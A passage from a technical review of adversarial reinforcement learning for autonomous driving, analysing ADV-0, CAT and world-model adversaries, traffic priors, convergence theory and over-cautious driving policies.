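and settles at $x=0.4k$, half as far out as before. It stops there because leaning further would provoke more braking. For $k=0.5$ it earns 0.08 against the penalised adversary, compared with 0 at the earlier resting point. The two solutions differ because the adversary pays a penalty that the driver does not receive, so the game is no longer zero-sum. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that Stackelberg equilibria are preferable to Nash equilibria because they exist more generally, are less ambiguous and can leave the players better off.

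The difficulty is computing the follower's response. According to *CoNav-UAV* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, existing methods need a follower whose objective is differentiable in the leader's parameters, linear function approximation, known objectives and dynamics, or the ability to look up the follower's best response. Its own system, built on large pretrained models, met none of these conditions, so the paper went back to updating the two players in turns.

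There is some evidence that the leader-follower approach steadies training. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes adversarial training of several agents as quite unstable and reformulates it with the policy as leader. This makes the optimisation problem smoother, and the resulting policies do better in lightly perturbed environments than those from ordinary adversarial training. In driving, *TSC* (2026) uses leaders and followers for cooperation, with some cars adapting to others that have priority. Its theoretical guarantee covers a follower's update while the leaders stay fixed, and assumes an accurate value estimate. In practice the leaders keep learning, so the guarantee does not extend to the whole training process.

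### ADV-0's convergence theorem

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* offers a convergence theorem for a driving method. Theorem 3.1 states that ADV-0's idealised updates converge to a unique Nash equilibrium. The proof works with $V(s)$, an estimate of how much return the driver can still collect from state $s$, and improves it by repeatedly applying

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_{a}\min_{G}\Bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\Bigr)$$

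Here $G$ is the adversary's distribution over trajectories and $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the traffic prior, a model of how people drive. The KL divergence measures how far $G$ departs from $G_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty has the same role as the penalty of strength $k$ in the merge game.

Applying $\mathcal{T}$ to any two estimates, $V$ and $U$, shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly therefore converges to the same estimate from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error falls to a tenth of its initial size within about 230 applications.

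The theorem guarantees much less about training than it may seem to, because each application of $\mathcal{T}$ solves the contest at every state exactly. A single application would solve the merge game, which lasts one move. The outward spiral doesn't arise because it is caused by the two players taking small steps in response to each other, which the theorem excludes.

The proof also has a gap. The driver picks a single action $a$, and the proof computes the adversary's best response to each action separately, as if the adversary could see the driver's choice. In the merge game with a weak penalty, a driver whose choice is visible gets close to −1, while the equilibrium gives it about 0. The formula as it stands therefore does not always produce a Nash equilibrium. The gap looks repairable, because the shrinking argument still works if the driver may randomise.

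The theorem makes three main assumptions, and the practical algorithm breaks all of them.

| Assumption | What ADV-0 does in practice |
|---|---|
| Exact inner optimisation: the adversary responds optimally to the current driver | Samples 32 candidate trajectories per scene, estimates how much each would hurt the driver, and adjusts the trajectory model accordingly |
| Exact policy improvement: the driver finds the best action at every state | Updates a neural network with standard reinforcement learning algorithms |
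| A regularised game: the KL penalty counts in both players' objective | Applies the penalty to the adversary only and trains the driver on its ordinary reward |

The ADV-0 paper acknowledges these departures and measures part of the first. Its quick estimate picked the most damaging of the 32 candidates 61 percent of the time and correctly ranked pairs with clearly different effects 80 percent of the time. The driver's average return was 29.9 against the attacks chosen this way and 27.6 against the worst candidates, so the approximation looks decent within the sample. The paper does not measure how much worse an attack outside the sample could be.

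The paper describes the third departure, leaving out the penalty, as intentional. This would not change the resting point in the merge game, because the penalty there doesn't depend on what the driver does. In the theorem's game, the penalty applies at every state and the driver influences which states come up, so leaving it out could lead to a different policy.

### Forgetting, and keeping several adversaries

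Cycling is a practical problem because the driver forgets what it learned earlier. A driver that has learned to go ahead of a braking car has unlearned how to deal with one that holds its speed. If the adversary attacks only the driver's current weakness, training no longer covers its old ones.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested a related weakness, overfitting to a single adversary. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. With several adversaries, the robot has to learn a gait that copes with wind from either side.

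Their method starts several adversaries from different random networks and picks one at random for each episode. The driver, here a simulated robot's controller, learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it is picked for. They trained ten runs of each variant and tested them with eight combinations of friction not used in training. The table gives the average reward. The last column shows robots trained without an adversary but with randomly varied mass and friction.

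| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, but the gain ranged from 75 percent on the hopper to 2 percent on the ant. On the hopper, performance peaked at three adversaries and generally declined as more were added, perhaps because the total amount of training was fixed and each adversary got a smaller share. Randomising mass and friction gave the best results on two robots but poor results on the third, where the policy had specialised in low friction and did worse in other conditions.

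On a separate set of validation tasks, the hopper scored slightly lower when trained with a single adversary than with none (1,094 against 1,182), whereas Pinto and colleagues had found that an adversary helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the design of the earlier adversary, which pushed on carefully chosen parts of the robot's body, while their own adversary added its commands to the robot's.

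They say they do not know why populations help. The merge game suggests that having more adversaries is not enough by itself. If several adversaries each take gradient steps against the same driver, they all move by the same amount, $-s\,x$. Their average then follows the same spiral as a single adversary, at least until some of them reach the limits of their range. A population probably helps more when the driver can be made to fail in many different ways, because adversaries with different starting points can then find different ones.

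Fictitious self-play deals with forgetting more directly, by keeping past opponents. Ma and colleagues had success with it, but only when they combined it with a softer adversary reward.

Policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose more carefully how much weight each old opponent should get. The method keeps a list of driver policies and a list of adversaries:

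1. Play every driver against every adversary and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute the equilibrium of that table, which gives a probability for each policy on each list.
3. Train a new driver against the equilibrium mixture of adversaries, and a new adversary against the mixture of drivers.
4. Add both to the lists and repeat until neither new policy does better than the existing mixture.

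Suppose the merge game starts with a driver that goes behind and an adversary that holds. The first round adds an adversary that brakes, and the second adds a driver that goes ahead. The table now contains the whole game, and the procedure stops at an equilibrium where each side plays each of its two policies half the time. In traffic, step 3 requires a full reinforcement learning run for each new policy, and the table in step 1 needs an entry for every pairing of a driver with an adversary. The result is a mixture of policies, so a car would have to draw one at random at the start of a trip, or designers would have to train a single network to imitate the mixture.

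Replay buffers preserve past experience using fewer resources than stored opponents. The ADV-0 paper argues that the older data left in a buffer of recent experience helps keep the driver from overfitting to one pattern of attack. But a buffer stores only what happened to earlier versions of the driver, so unlike a stored opponent, it cannot show how an old adversary would respond to the new driver.

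### Driving methods that update or freeze the adversary

Recent driving research has mostly kept to one adversary. The main disagreement is whether to go on training it.

The ADV-0 paper compared a fixed adversary with one that kept adapting. The fixed adversary learned only from the initial driver's weaknesses and then stayed unchanged for a million steps of driver training. Over five runs each, the driver crashed in 37.8 percent of test episodes with the fixed adversary and 25.5 percent with the adapting one. A driver trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 34.4 percent, less often than the one trained with the fixed adversary, but it completed less of its route.

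*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice, although it shares two authors, Jian Sun and Wei Ma, with the ADV-0 paper. Its method runs a single round, in which the adversary trains against a fixed planner and the planner then trains against the frozen adversary. Nie, Mei and colleagues wanted to train a large model that predicts traffic one motion token at a time, and they considered simultaneous updates of two such models too unstable.

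To keep that adversary relevant, they hold the new planner close to the old one. Their analysis bounds the error from freezing the adversary as long as the planner does not move far. In the merge game, such a limit would let a driver that always goes behind shift only partway towards going ahead, but nothing would make it stop at the equilibrium. The limit also restricts how much the planner can improve in one round.

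### A flat learning curve is weak evidence

Most papers judge convergence by whether the driver's return has stopped changing. That test would be badly misleading in the merge game. As the players circle the equilibrium, the payoff $xy$ is positive for half of each orbit and negative for the other half, and with small steps it averages almost exactly 0, which is also the value of the game. A smoothed learning curve would therefore look the same whether the players had reached equilibrium or were orbiting it at full distance, where an adversary could bring the driver's payoff down to −1.

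Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks when they swapped adversaries between robots from different training runs. Robots trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very poorly against one from any other run. The adversaries all had the same powers, so a policy at the minimax solution would have had a guaranteed minimum score against all of them. Robots trained against three adversaries generally still scored well after the swap.

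None of ADV-0's five runs diverged over two million steps, twice the usual training length. But training was also stable in the same test when a fixed traffic model supplied the attacks, so this does not establish that the theorem's conditions prevented divergence. The adaptive adversary also drifted further from its starting point than the fixed-model variants did. In preliminary experiments, a standard reinforcement learning adversary trained from scratch to produce whole trajectories failed to converge. Tying the adversary to a model of human traffic may therefore be what makes this kind of training workable, even where it does not lead to an equilibrium.

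## Adversarial traffic tied to a model of human driving

An adversary rewarded only when the driver fails has no incentive to drive like a person. Wachi used a hand-set bonus for normal driving to stop such adversaries from ramming the driver. Later methods use a traffic prior, a probability model learned from recorded driving that predicts where a road user is likely to go next. The adversary chooses among the movements the prior predicts, or is penalized for departing from them. This narrows the set $\Psi$ of behaviours open to the adversary in the minimax objective.

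### Re-weighting predicted paths by their chance of collision

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, turned recorded scenes into attacks with the help of a motion predictor. Given the map and the first second of a scene, the predictor proposes 32 paths that one other car might take over the next eight seconds, with a probability for each. CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) picks the path with the highest score:

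$$\text{score}(Y)=\underbrace{P(Y\mid X)}_{\text{traffic prior}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{5}\;\underbrace{P(E_j)}_{\text{ego path}}\;\underbrace{c(E_j,Y)}_{\text{collision}}$$

$X$ is the scene so far, $Y$ is a candidate path, and $E_1,\dots,E_5$ are the paths the ego vehicle took the last five times the policy drove this scene. The collision term $c$ equals $0.99^k$ if the two cars first touch at step $k$, and 0 if they never do. At ten steps per second, $c$ is 0.90 for a collision after one second and 0.45 for one after eight seconds.

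By Bayes' rule, the score is proportional to the probability that the other car took path $Y$, given that a crash happened. The derivation assumes that the ego vehicle reacts to the other car, but not the reverse. The implementation simplifies further by using stored ego paths from earlier episodes, which cannot respond to the new attack. These paths still target the attack at the policy's recent driving.

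The simulator then replays the chosen path, the policy drives against it and learns, and the new ego path replaces the oldest one in the store. The predictor never changes. CAT takes about 3 seconds to generate an attack for each scene, compared with about 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier method that searches for attacks by gradient descent. The two methods made a pre-trained policy crash about equally often, in 69 percent of scenes for CAT and 66 percent for STRIVE.

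Zhang and colleagues trained policies in MetaDrive on 400 scenes from WOMD and tested them on 100 others. The table gives percentages.

| Traffic in training | Crashes, replayed traffic | Route completed, replayed traffic | Crashes, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9 | 72.9 | 43.3 |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6 | 62.4 | 30.3 |
| CAT attacks prepared before training | 17.2 | 68.9 | 37.0 |
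| CAT attacks on the current policy | 13.4 | 72.5 | 28.2 |

The rule-based attacks redraw the other car's path to intercept the ego vehicle, regardless of how people drive. Training on them reduced crashes, but the policy became so cautious that it covered much less of its route. CAT reduced crashes further with almost no loss of progress. Generating attacks against the current policy also helped, since attacks prepared in advance against the recorded human driver were less useful. With 100 test scenes, the improvement in replayed traffic is six or seven scenes. The attacks in the last column come from the same generator that CAT used in training.

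### From collision chance to the driver's return

ADV-0 keeps the predictor and the 32 candidates, but scores each path by how much it lowers the driver's return. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* first describes the adversary's goal as making the return fall below a threshold. Such an all-or-nothing goal gives a learning algorithm little to follow, so the method replaces it with the return itself:

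$$\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\bigl[J(\pi_\theta,Y)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\le\delta$$

The adversary chooses a distribution $q$ over paths, $p$ is the traffic prior, and $\delta$ limits how far $q$ may depart from it. The standard way to solve such a problem is to drop the limit and charge a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence. The quantity to minimise can then be rewritten as

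$$\mathbb{E}_q[J]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\tau\log Z,\qquad q^*(Y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(Y)\,e^{-J(\pi_\theta,Y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $q^*$ sum to 1. The last term does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $q=q^*$. So the best adversary multiplies each path's prior probability by a factor that grows as the driver's return falls.

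The temperature $\tau$ sets how much more a path must lower the return to make up for being less likely under the prior. A path that is ten times less likely must lower the return by a further $2.3\,\tau$ points to be chosen equally often.

### Three paths at two temperatures

Suppose a car in the next lane can do one of three things. If it stays in its lane, the driver gets a return of 10. If it cuts in closely, the current policy brakes too late and hits it, for a return of 2. If it swerves straight into the ego vehicle's side, which no policy could avoid, the return is 0. The prior gives these paths probabilities of 90, 9.9 and 0.1 percent.

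| Path | Prior | $q^*$ at $\tau=5$ | $q^*$ at $\tau=1$ | $\tau=1$, prior left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 90% | 64.4% | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| Cuts in | 9.9% | 35.1% | 92.8% | 11.9% |
| Swerves into the ego vehicle | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 88.1% |

At $\tau=5$ the traffic is mostly ordinary, but with many more cut-ins than usual. At $\tau=1$ the adversary nearly always cuts in. This attack is the most useful for training because a better driver could avoid the crash. Below about $\tau=0.44$ the swerve becomes the most likely path. A prior therefore restrains the adversary only if the temperature is high enough relative to the differences in return between paths.

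The last column matters because ADV-0 draws candidates from the predictor and then chooses among them with probabilities proportional to $e^{-J/\tau}$, without multiplying by the prior again. That would be correct if the candidates were independent random draws, because likely paths would then appear on the list more often. But the predictor's settings include a filter that removes near-duplicates, so a common manoeuvre probably gets no more places on the list than a rare one. If so, the prior determines which paths are on the list but has little influence on the choice among them.

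The ADV-0 paper compared several sampling temperatures, and 0.1 worked best. Results were worse near zero, where the adversary always takes the most harmful candidate path, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the driver early in training. They were also worse at 5.0, because the attacks became close to random variation. Even 0.1 is very low on ADV-0's reward scale, where a collision subtracts 10 points. At that temperature, a path is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose estimated return is one point higher. Unless the code rescales the returns first, chance affects the choice only among paths that are almost equally harmful.

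### Estimating the return from stored paths

Simulating all 32 candidates for every attack would be too slow, so ADV-0 estimates how the ego vehicle would score against each one. Like CAT, it stores the ego vehicle's last five paths in each scene, and it overlays each candidate on them. The score for each path is the ego vehicle's progress along its route, plus 10 points for finishing and minus 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. Counting stops at the first collision. The estimate is the average score over the five paths. In a new scene, the policy first drives once in recorded traffic to provide a path.

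This shortcut makes the method more similar to CAT. Because the stored paths are fixed, a candidate can change the estimate only by colliding with one of them. An earlier collision lowers the estimate more because the ego vehicle loses more progress. The calculation leaves out cases where a new attack would make the policy stop at a junction or swerve off the road.

Such failures nevertheless became more common when the estimate was used to choose the attack. The paper reports 12,800 simulations in which the policy could react. They cover every candidate in 20 held-out scenes, at four stages of training in each of five training runs.

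| Attack chosen by | Driver's return | Crashes | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the prior | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Chance of collision only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| ADV-0's estimate | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Full simulation of every candidate | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

ADV-0's choices caused slightly fewer crashes than the collision-only choices, but many more failures of other kinds. This may be because a path that would hit the ego vehicle early forces a more violent evasive manoeuvre. The estimate reduced return about 85 percent as much as full simulation did, and its top four candidates included the actual worst one 84 percent of the time.

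That accuracy seems to be enough for training. The resulting policies crashed in 23.7 percent of tests when the adversary was trained with exact simulated returns, and in 24.0 percent when it was trained with the estimate. A version that considered only collisions gave 27.0 percent.

### Training the predictor on pairs of paths

Re-weighting can only pick from the paths on the list. As the policy improves, its remaining weaknesses involve paths that the predictor seldom proposes, so ADV-0 also trains the predictor. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use to tune language models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. In ADV-0 a pair consists of two paths for the same car. The "preferred" path, $Y_w$, is the one with the lower estimated return for the driver, and $Y_l$ is the other. The loss for the pair is

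$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)}-\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right]\right)$$

where $G_\psi$ is the predictor in training, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reducing the loss makes the harmful path more likely, and the harmless one less likely, than they were in the original model.

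The formula for $q^*$ explains why this should lead to the best adversary. Solving it for the return gives

$$-J(\pi_\theta,Y)=\tau\log\frac{q^*(Y)}{p(Y)}+\tau\log Z$$

Subtracting this expression for one path from the same expression for another cancels $Z$, which would be impractical to compute. A model that correctly accounts for the preferences between paths must therefore match $q^*$. ADV-0 does not need to train a separate network to estimate the adversary's rewards or use the high-variance gradients of ordinary reinforcement learning over whole trajectories.

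ADV-0 generates new pairs at every adversary update and labels them using the policy's latest stored paths. It takes 32 scenes at a time, with up to eight pairs per scene. To prevent small errors in the estimated returns from determining the label, it keeps only pairs whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and whose paths are more than 2 metres apart.

The match with $q^*$ requires preferences with some randomness, so that a path with a slightly lower return wins only slightly more than half the time. ADV-0 instead always labels the path with the lower return as the winner. For a pair whose label stays the same, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two paths widens, so it has no minimum at which training should stop. At ADV-0's setting of $\tau=0.05$ for this step, making the harmful path four times as likely relative to the harmless one raises $\sigma$ only from 0.50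 to 0.52. The small learning rate and short updates therefore probably help keep the predictor close to human driving.

Most of the adversary's strength comes from re-weighting the predictor's probabilities by return, and training the predictor makes the attacks somewhat stronger. A policy trained on recorded traffic crashed in 12.5 percent of scenes when the other car's path was chosen using the original predictor's probabilities. Re-weighting raised this to 36.3 percent, and training the predictor as well raised it to 40.7 percent. Training the predictor also raised the share of attacks that fell into rare types of trajectory from 14 to 25 percent.

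*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* uses preference pairs to train one model towards harmful paths and another towards realistic ones. It then blends the two models' parameters so that users can set the strength of the attacks after training.

### Crash rates after training with ADV-0

The main experiment trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, five times each, on 400 WOMD scenes, and tested them on 100 others. The table gives the average percentage of episodes that ended in a crash and, in the last column, the share of the route the policy completed.

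| Training method | Replayed traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | Route completed, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 21.7 | 74.2 |
| ADV-0, predictor not trained | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 23.9 | 71.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 26.1 | 72.0 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 27.9 | 68.2 |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 69.2 |

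ADV-0 did best in every column, including against attacks it had not trained on. It also handled CAT's attacks better than the policies trained on those attacks did. Attacks that cause more crashes are not always better for training. The rule-based attacks caused by far the most crashes when used to test a policy trained on recorded traffic (70 percent of scenes, compared with 41 percent for ADV-0's attacks), but training on them brought almost no improvement in replayed traffic.

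The results behind these averages varied somewhat by algorithm. With GRPO, which judges each episode against others from the same starting point, ADV-0 policies crashed almost as often in replayed scenes as policies trained on recorded traffic alone (17.7 against 18.0 percent). With TD3, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues had used, ADV-0 policies crashed more often than CAT policies in replayed traffic (18.7 against 16.0 percent), although they did better under attack. The gain in ordinary scenes is therefore less certain than the gain against adversaries.

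The choice of preference method also mattered. In the TD3 setting, ADV-0 policies crashed in 25.5 percent of episodes, averaged over the table's four kinds of test traffic and a fifth adversary. The rate was 29.1 percent with a rival method that trained the predictor by ordinary policy gradients, using the same preferences together with human demonstrations. ADV-0 needs moderately more computation than CAT, taking 5.9 hours for a million training steps compared with 4.0.

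ADV-0 can also fine-tune planners, which propose a whole path and leave the steering to a controller. Fine-tuning lowered the average crash rates of two planners that had learned by imitating human drivers, from 35.7 to 26.3 percent and from 39.6 to 30.5 percent. Most of the improvement was again in adversarial traffic, and the rates in replayed traffic fell by only two or three percentage points.

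### Turning a traffic model into the adversary

CAT and ADV-0 fix the attacker's path before the episode begins. *World Models as Adversaries*, from July 2026, makes the whole traffic model the adversary, so attackers can choose a new movement at every step. Nie and colleagues start with a model that predicts normal traffic one small movement at a time. Plan-R1, the planner they want to improve, works the same way.

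Each surrounding vehicle has a role, either background or attacker, which is set by adding a learned vector to the network's internal representation of that vehicle. The background vector starts at zero, so without attackers the model initially reproduces normal traffic. At most two vehicles may attack. One network picks the most promising attacker, and another picks its best partner. A classifier then adds the partner only if the partner is likely to lower the planner's score further.

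With two attackers, the method has to work out how much each contributed. It replays the scene with one attacker switched back to background and compares the planner's scores:

$$\text{credit}_i=U(\text{attackers without } i)-U(\text{all attackers})$$

If the planner scores 0.9 when car $i$ drives normally and 0.6 when it attacks, car $i$ receives a credit of 0.3. A second term compares the full attack with a scene where both cars drive normally, because two cars can box in the ego vehicle even if neither would hinder it alone. Wachi's reruns served the same purpose.

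A KL penalty keeps the model's background behaviour close to that of the original traffic model. The penalty constrains the attackers less directly. Their behaviour derives from the pretrained model, and they use the same set of possible movements. The selection step also penalises candidates that leave the road or move implausibly.

Nie and colleagues fine-tune the planner against the frozen adversary and compare its score under each attack with the original planner's score under the same attack. They call the shortfall "regret", although it is measured against the original planner rather than the best achievable score. Training gives extra weight to the worse of the one-car and two-car attacks. For example, if the two-car attack is worse and has a probability of 10 percent, focusing training on the worst 20 percent of cases raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Two further penalties keep the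 planner's behaviour and its score in normal traffic close to those of the original.

The tests used nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded driving that scores planners out of 100, and InterPlan, which adds difficult interactions.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes, replayed traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, reactive traffic | 77.20 | 78.48 |
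| nuPlan, random scenes, replayed traffic | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan, long-tail selection | 34.89 | 40.70 |

The gains were largest in difficult interactions, and ordinary driving did not get worse. But PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, still scored higher on both InterPlan tests (69.64 and 45.93).

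Most of the improvement on hard scenes seems to come from the extra weight on the worst attacks. Two variants without it scored 76.80 and 77.40 on the hard scenes with replayed traffic, no better than the original planner. Removing the penalties that protect normal driving left the hard-scene score almost unchanged, at 80.20, but lowered the score on random scenes with reactive traffic from 90.71 to 88.60.

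Nie and colleagues also tried training the two models alternately. One of three runs failed, training took 2.35 times as much computation, and the planner scored 78.30 on the hard scenes. ADV-0 had found that an adversary that keeps adapting works better than a frozen one, but the two experiments started differently. ADV-0's policies began with no driving skill and changed a lot during training, so a frozen adversary soon became outdated. Plan-R1 was already a good planner and was allowed to change only a little.

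Replacing normal traffic with the learned attackers lowered the average score of seven planners only slightly, from 70.24 to 67.46. The progress component of the score fell by about 4.6 points on average and the collision component by only 0.4, and two planners had slightly better collision scores under attack. The attackers mostly obstructed the planners, which is the behaviour Fan and colleagues warned of when an adversary's reward includes the driver's progress, though here it may also reflect the limits on how the attackers can move.

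### What a traffic prior cannot guarantee

In CAT and ADV-0, the prior probability of the other car's path does not depend on what the ego vehicle does in the meantime. Suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge at the same moment. In recorded traffic, each goes first half the time and the other always waits, so the prior probability that the other car goes is 0.5. If the ego vehicle also goes, the cars crash, but the attack still has a probability of 0.5 under the prior, even though no recorded driver went when the other car did. The relevant probability is that of the other car's path given the ego vehicle's movements, which is zero here.

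A fixed path makes this worse, because the attacking car carries on even if the ego vehicle has already stopped in front of it. ADV-0's realism measure would not detect this, since it also scores one trajectory at a time. The attackers in Nie and colleagues' work observe the ego vehicle at every step and could brake for it. But their training rewards them for lowering the planner's score, so they may also use those observations to block the ego vehicle's escape.

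The prior is also least reliable for the behaviour that leads to accidents. Recorded datasets contain very few crashes, so the predictor's probabilities for dangerous behaviour are largely extrapolation. A sleeping driver's drift across the centre line and a swerve that no human would make can both have a probability near zero, and the model has little basis for distinguishing them. Rare behaviour is also hard to sample. A manoeuvre with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only about 0.3 percent of sets of 32 independent draws, and preference learning cannot make it more common until it has appeared. The ADV-0 paper acknowledges this limit, and its theoretical bound on performance in real traffic covers only rare events that are plausible under the pretrained predictor.

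A small KL divergence also does not rule out absurd behaviour, because it is an average over all the paths that the adversary takes. If the adversary rams the ego vehicle in one episode out of 100, compared with one in a million under the prior, and otherwise follows the prior, the divergence is only about 0.08. Tripling the frequency of an ordinary manoeuvre, from 10 to 30 percent of episodes, produces a divergence almost twice as large.

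## Unavoidable crashes and over-cautious driving

A traffic prior makes ramming rare but does not rule it out, and some adversaries train without one. An adversary that forces crashes no driver could avoid keeps raising its score, but the driving policy then learns to stay away from other cars instead of learning how to drive.

### When every action ends in a crash

Most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a policy according to the advantage of each action:

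$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might choose there. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If a truck will hit the ego vehicle whatever the ego vehicle does, and every crash carries the same penalty, then all actions have the same $Q$ and zero advantage, so the policy learns nothing about braking or steering from that situation.

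The crash still lowers the value of the states that led to it. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction. Driving through earns 10 points, a crash costs 10, and waiting until the episode ends earns 0. If the adversary forces an unavoidable crash in a share $u$ of attempts, entering the junction is worth

$$10(1-u)-10u=10-20u$$

With $u=0.6$ this is −2, so the policy learns to wait. Waiting is the right choice in the training traffic, but on a real road, where $u$ might be one in a million, it gives up almost all of the 10 points. It can also be hard to unlearn, because a policy that always waits no longer collects experience of the junction and so may keep waiting even after the adversary has become milder.

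Discounting also slightly encourages over-cautious driving. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps per second, delaying an unavoidable crash by one second reduces its discounted penalty by about 10 percent, so braking can increase the policy's return even when it doesn't prevent the crash.

Mei and colleagues say they keep unsolvable scenarios out of training for the same two reasons: these scenarios provide no learning signal and lead to overly conservative driving.

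Dense traffic makes the problem worse. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* that a zero-sum adversary may rush into the opposite lane and hit the ego vehicle, which can hardly resist when there are many attackers. Their adversary therefore falsifies information instead of steering. The cars in their simulator tell each other how they weigh their own benefit against the group's. All the cars first learn to drive with true information. The researchers then freeze this driving skill and train an adversary to pass on false preferences, so that cars misjudge each other but otherwise drive as they learned to. In a comparison of six policies over 192,000 test episodes, theirs did better than the others in almost every kind of traffic it had not trained in. The design limits how violent an attack can become,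 but it does not check whether a given crash was avoidable.

### The price of worst-case play

Even when every crash is avoidable, preparing for the worst case can lower a driver's reward in ordinary traffic. In the merge game, the minimax driver earns 0 among ordinary drivers, while a driver who always goes behind earns 0.8. Whether the protection justifies this loss depends on how common adversaries are.

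Let $x$ again run from −1 (always ahead) to 1 (always behind), and let a share $\varepsilon$ of the other drivers be adversaries that have learned the driver's habits. For $x\ge 0$, the driver earns $0.8x$ among ordinary drivers and $-x$ against an adversary, so its average payoff is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,0.8x-\varepsilon x=(0.8-1.8\,\varepsilon)\,x$$

Always going behind is best as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.44. The minimax driver gives up all 0.8 points per merge for protection that is worthwhile only if nearly half of all drivers are adversarial.

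This driver does at least merge. To see how one unavoidable attack changes that, let the other car also ram, and let the driver wait at the top of the ramp at a small cost:

| | Other car holds | Other car brakes | Other car rams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver goes ahead | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Driver goes behind | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Driver waits | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Without the last column, the driver can guarantee itself a score of 0 by mixing the two manoeuvres, so it never waits. Once the column is added, any attempt to merge can lose it a full point, so the minimax driver always waits. It then scores −0.2 among ordinary drivers, a full point less than a driver that always goes behind.

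In this example, the definition of a solvable scenario excludes ramming only if failing to merge also counts as a failure. If only crashes count, the ramming scenario is solvable, because a driver who never merges is never hit.

### The freezing robot

In a dense crowd, a robot's motion planner may classify every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) shows that the robot can freeze even with exact predictions of everyone's path. When people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would readily make one, but the planner treats them as if they would not respond to the robot.

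Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. At densities close to one person per square metre, a planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that did not expect cooperation was too cautious, which made the robot slower and also led it to behave unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

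*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same problem for cars. To merge into a dense lane, the ego vehicle has to persuade another driver to leave room, and even perfect predictions of the other cars' paths are not enough. Trautman's robot froze in the dining hall because it wrongly assumed that nobody would make way. Adversarial training can teach a policy the same assumption by making it true during training, and the policy may keep acting on it among drivers who would have let it in.

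### Measuring over-caution

A crash rate cannot reveal over-cautious driving, since a car that stays parked will rarely crash. The most common additional measure is route completion, the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle covers. But a crash also ends the route, so a policy that crashes halfway in 15 of 100 episodes and one that stops halfway in 15 of 100 both complete 92.5 percent if they finish the rest. Reporting both measures distinguishes the two policies. In the CAT experiment, for example, the rule-based attacks produced a policy that crashed less but also covered less of its route, so crashes cannot explain the lost coverage.

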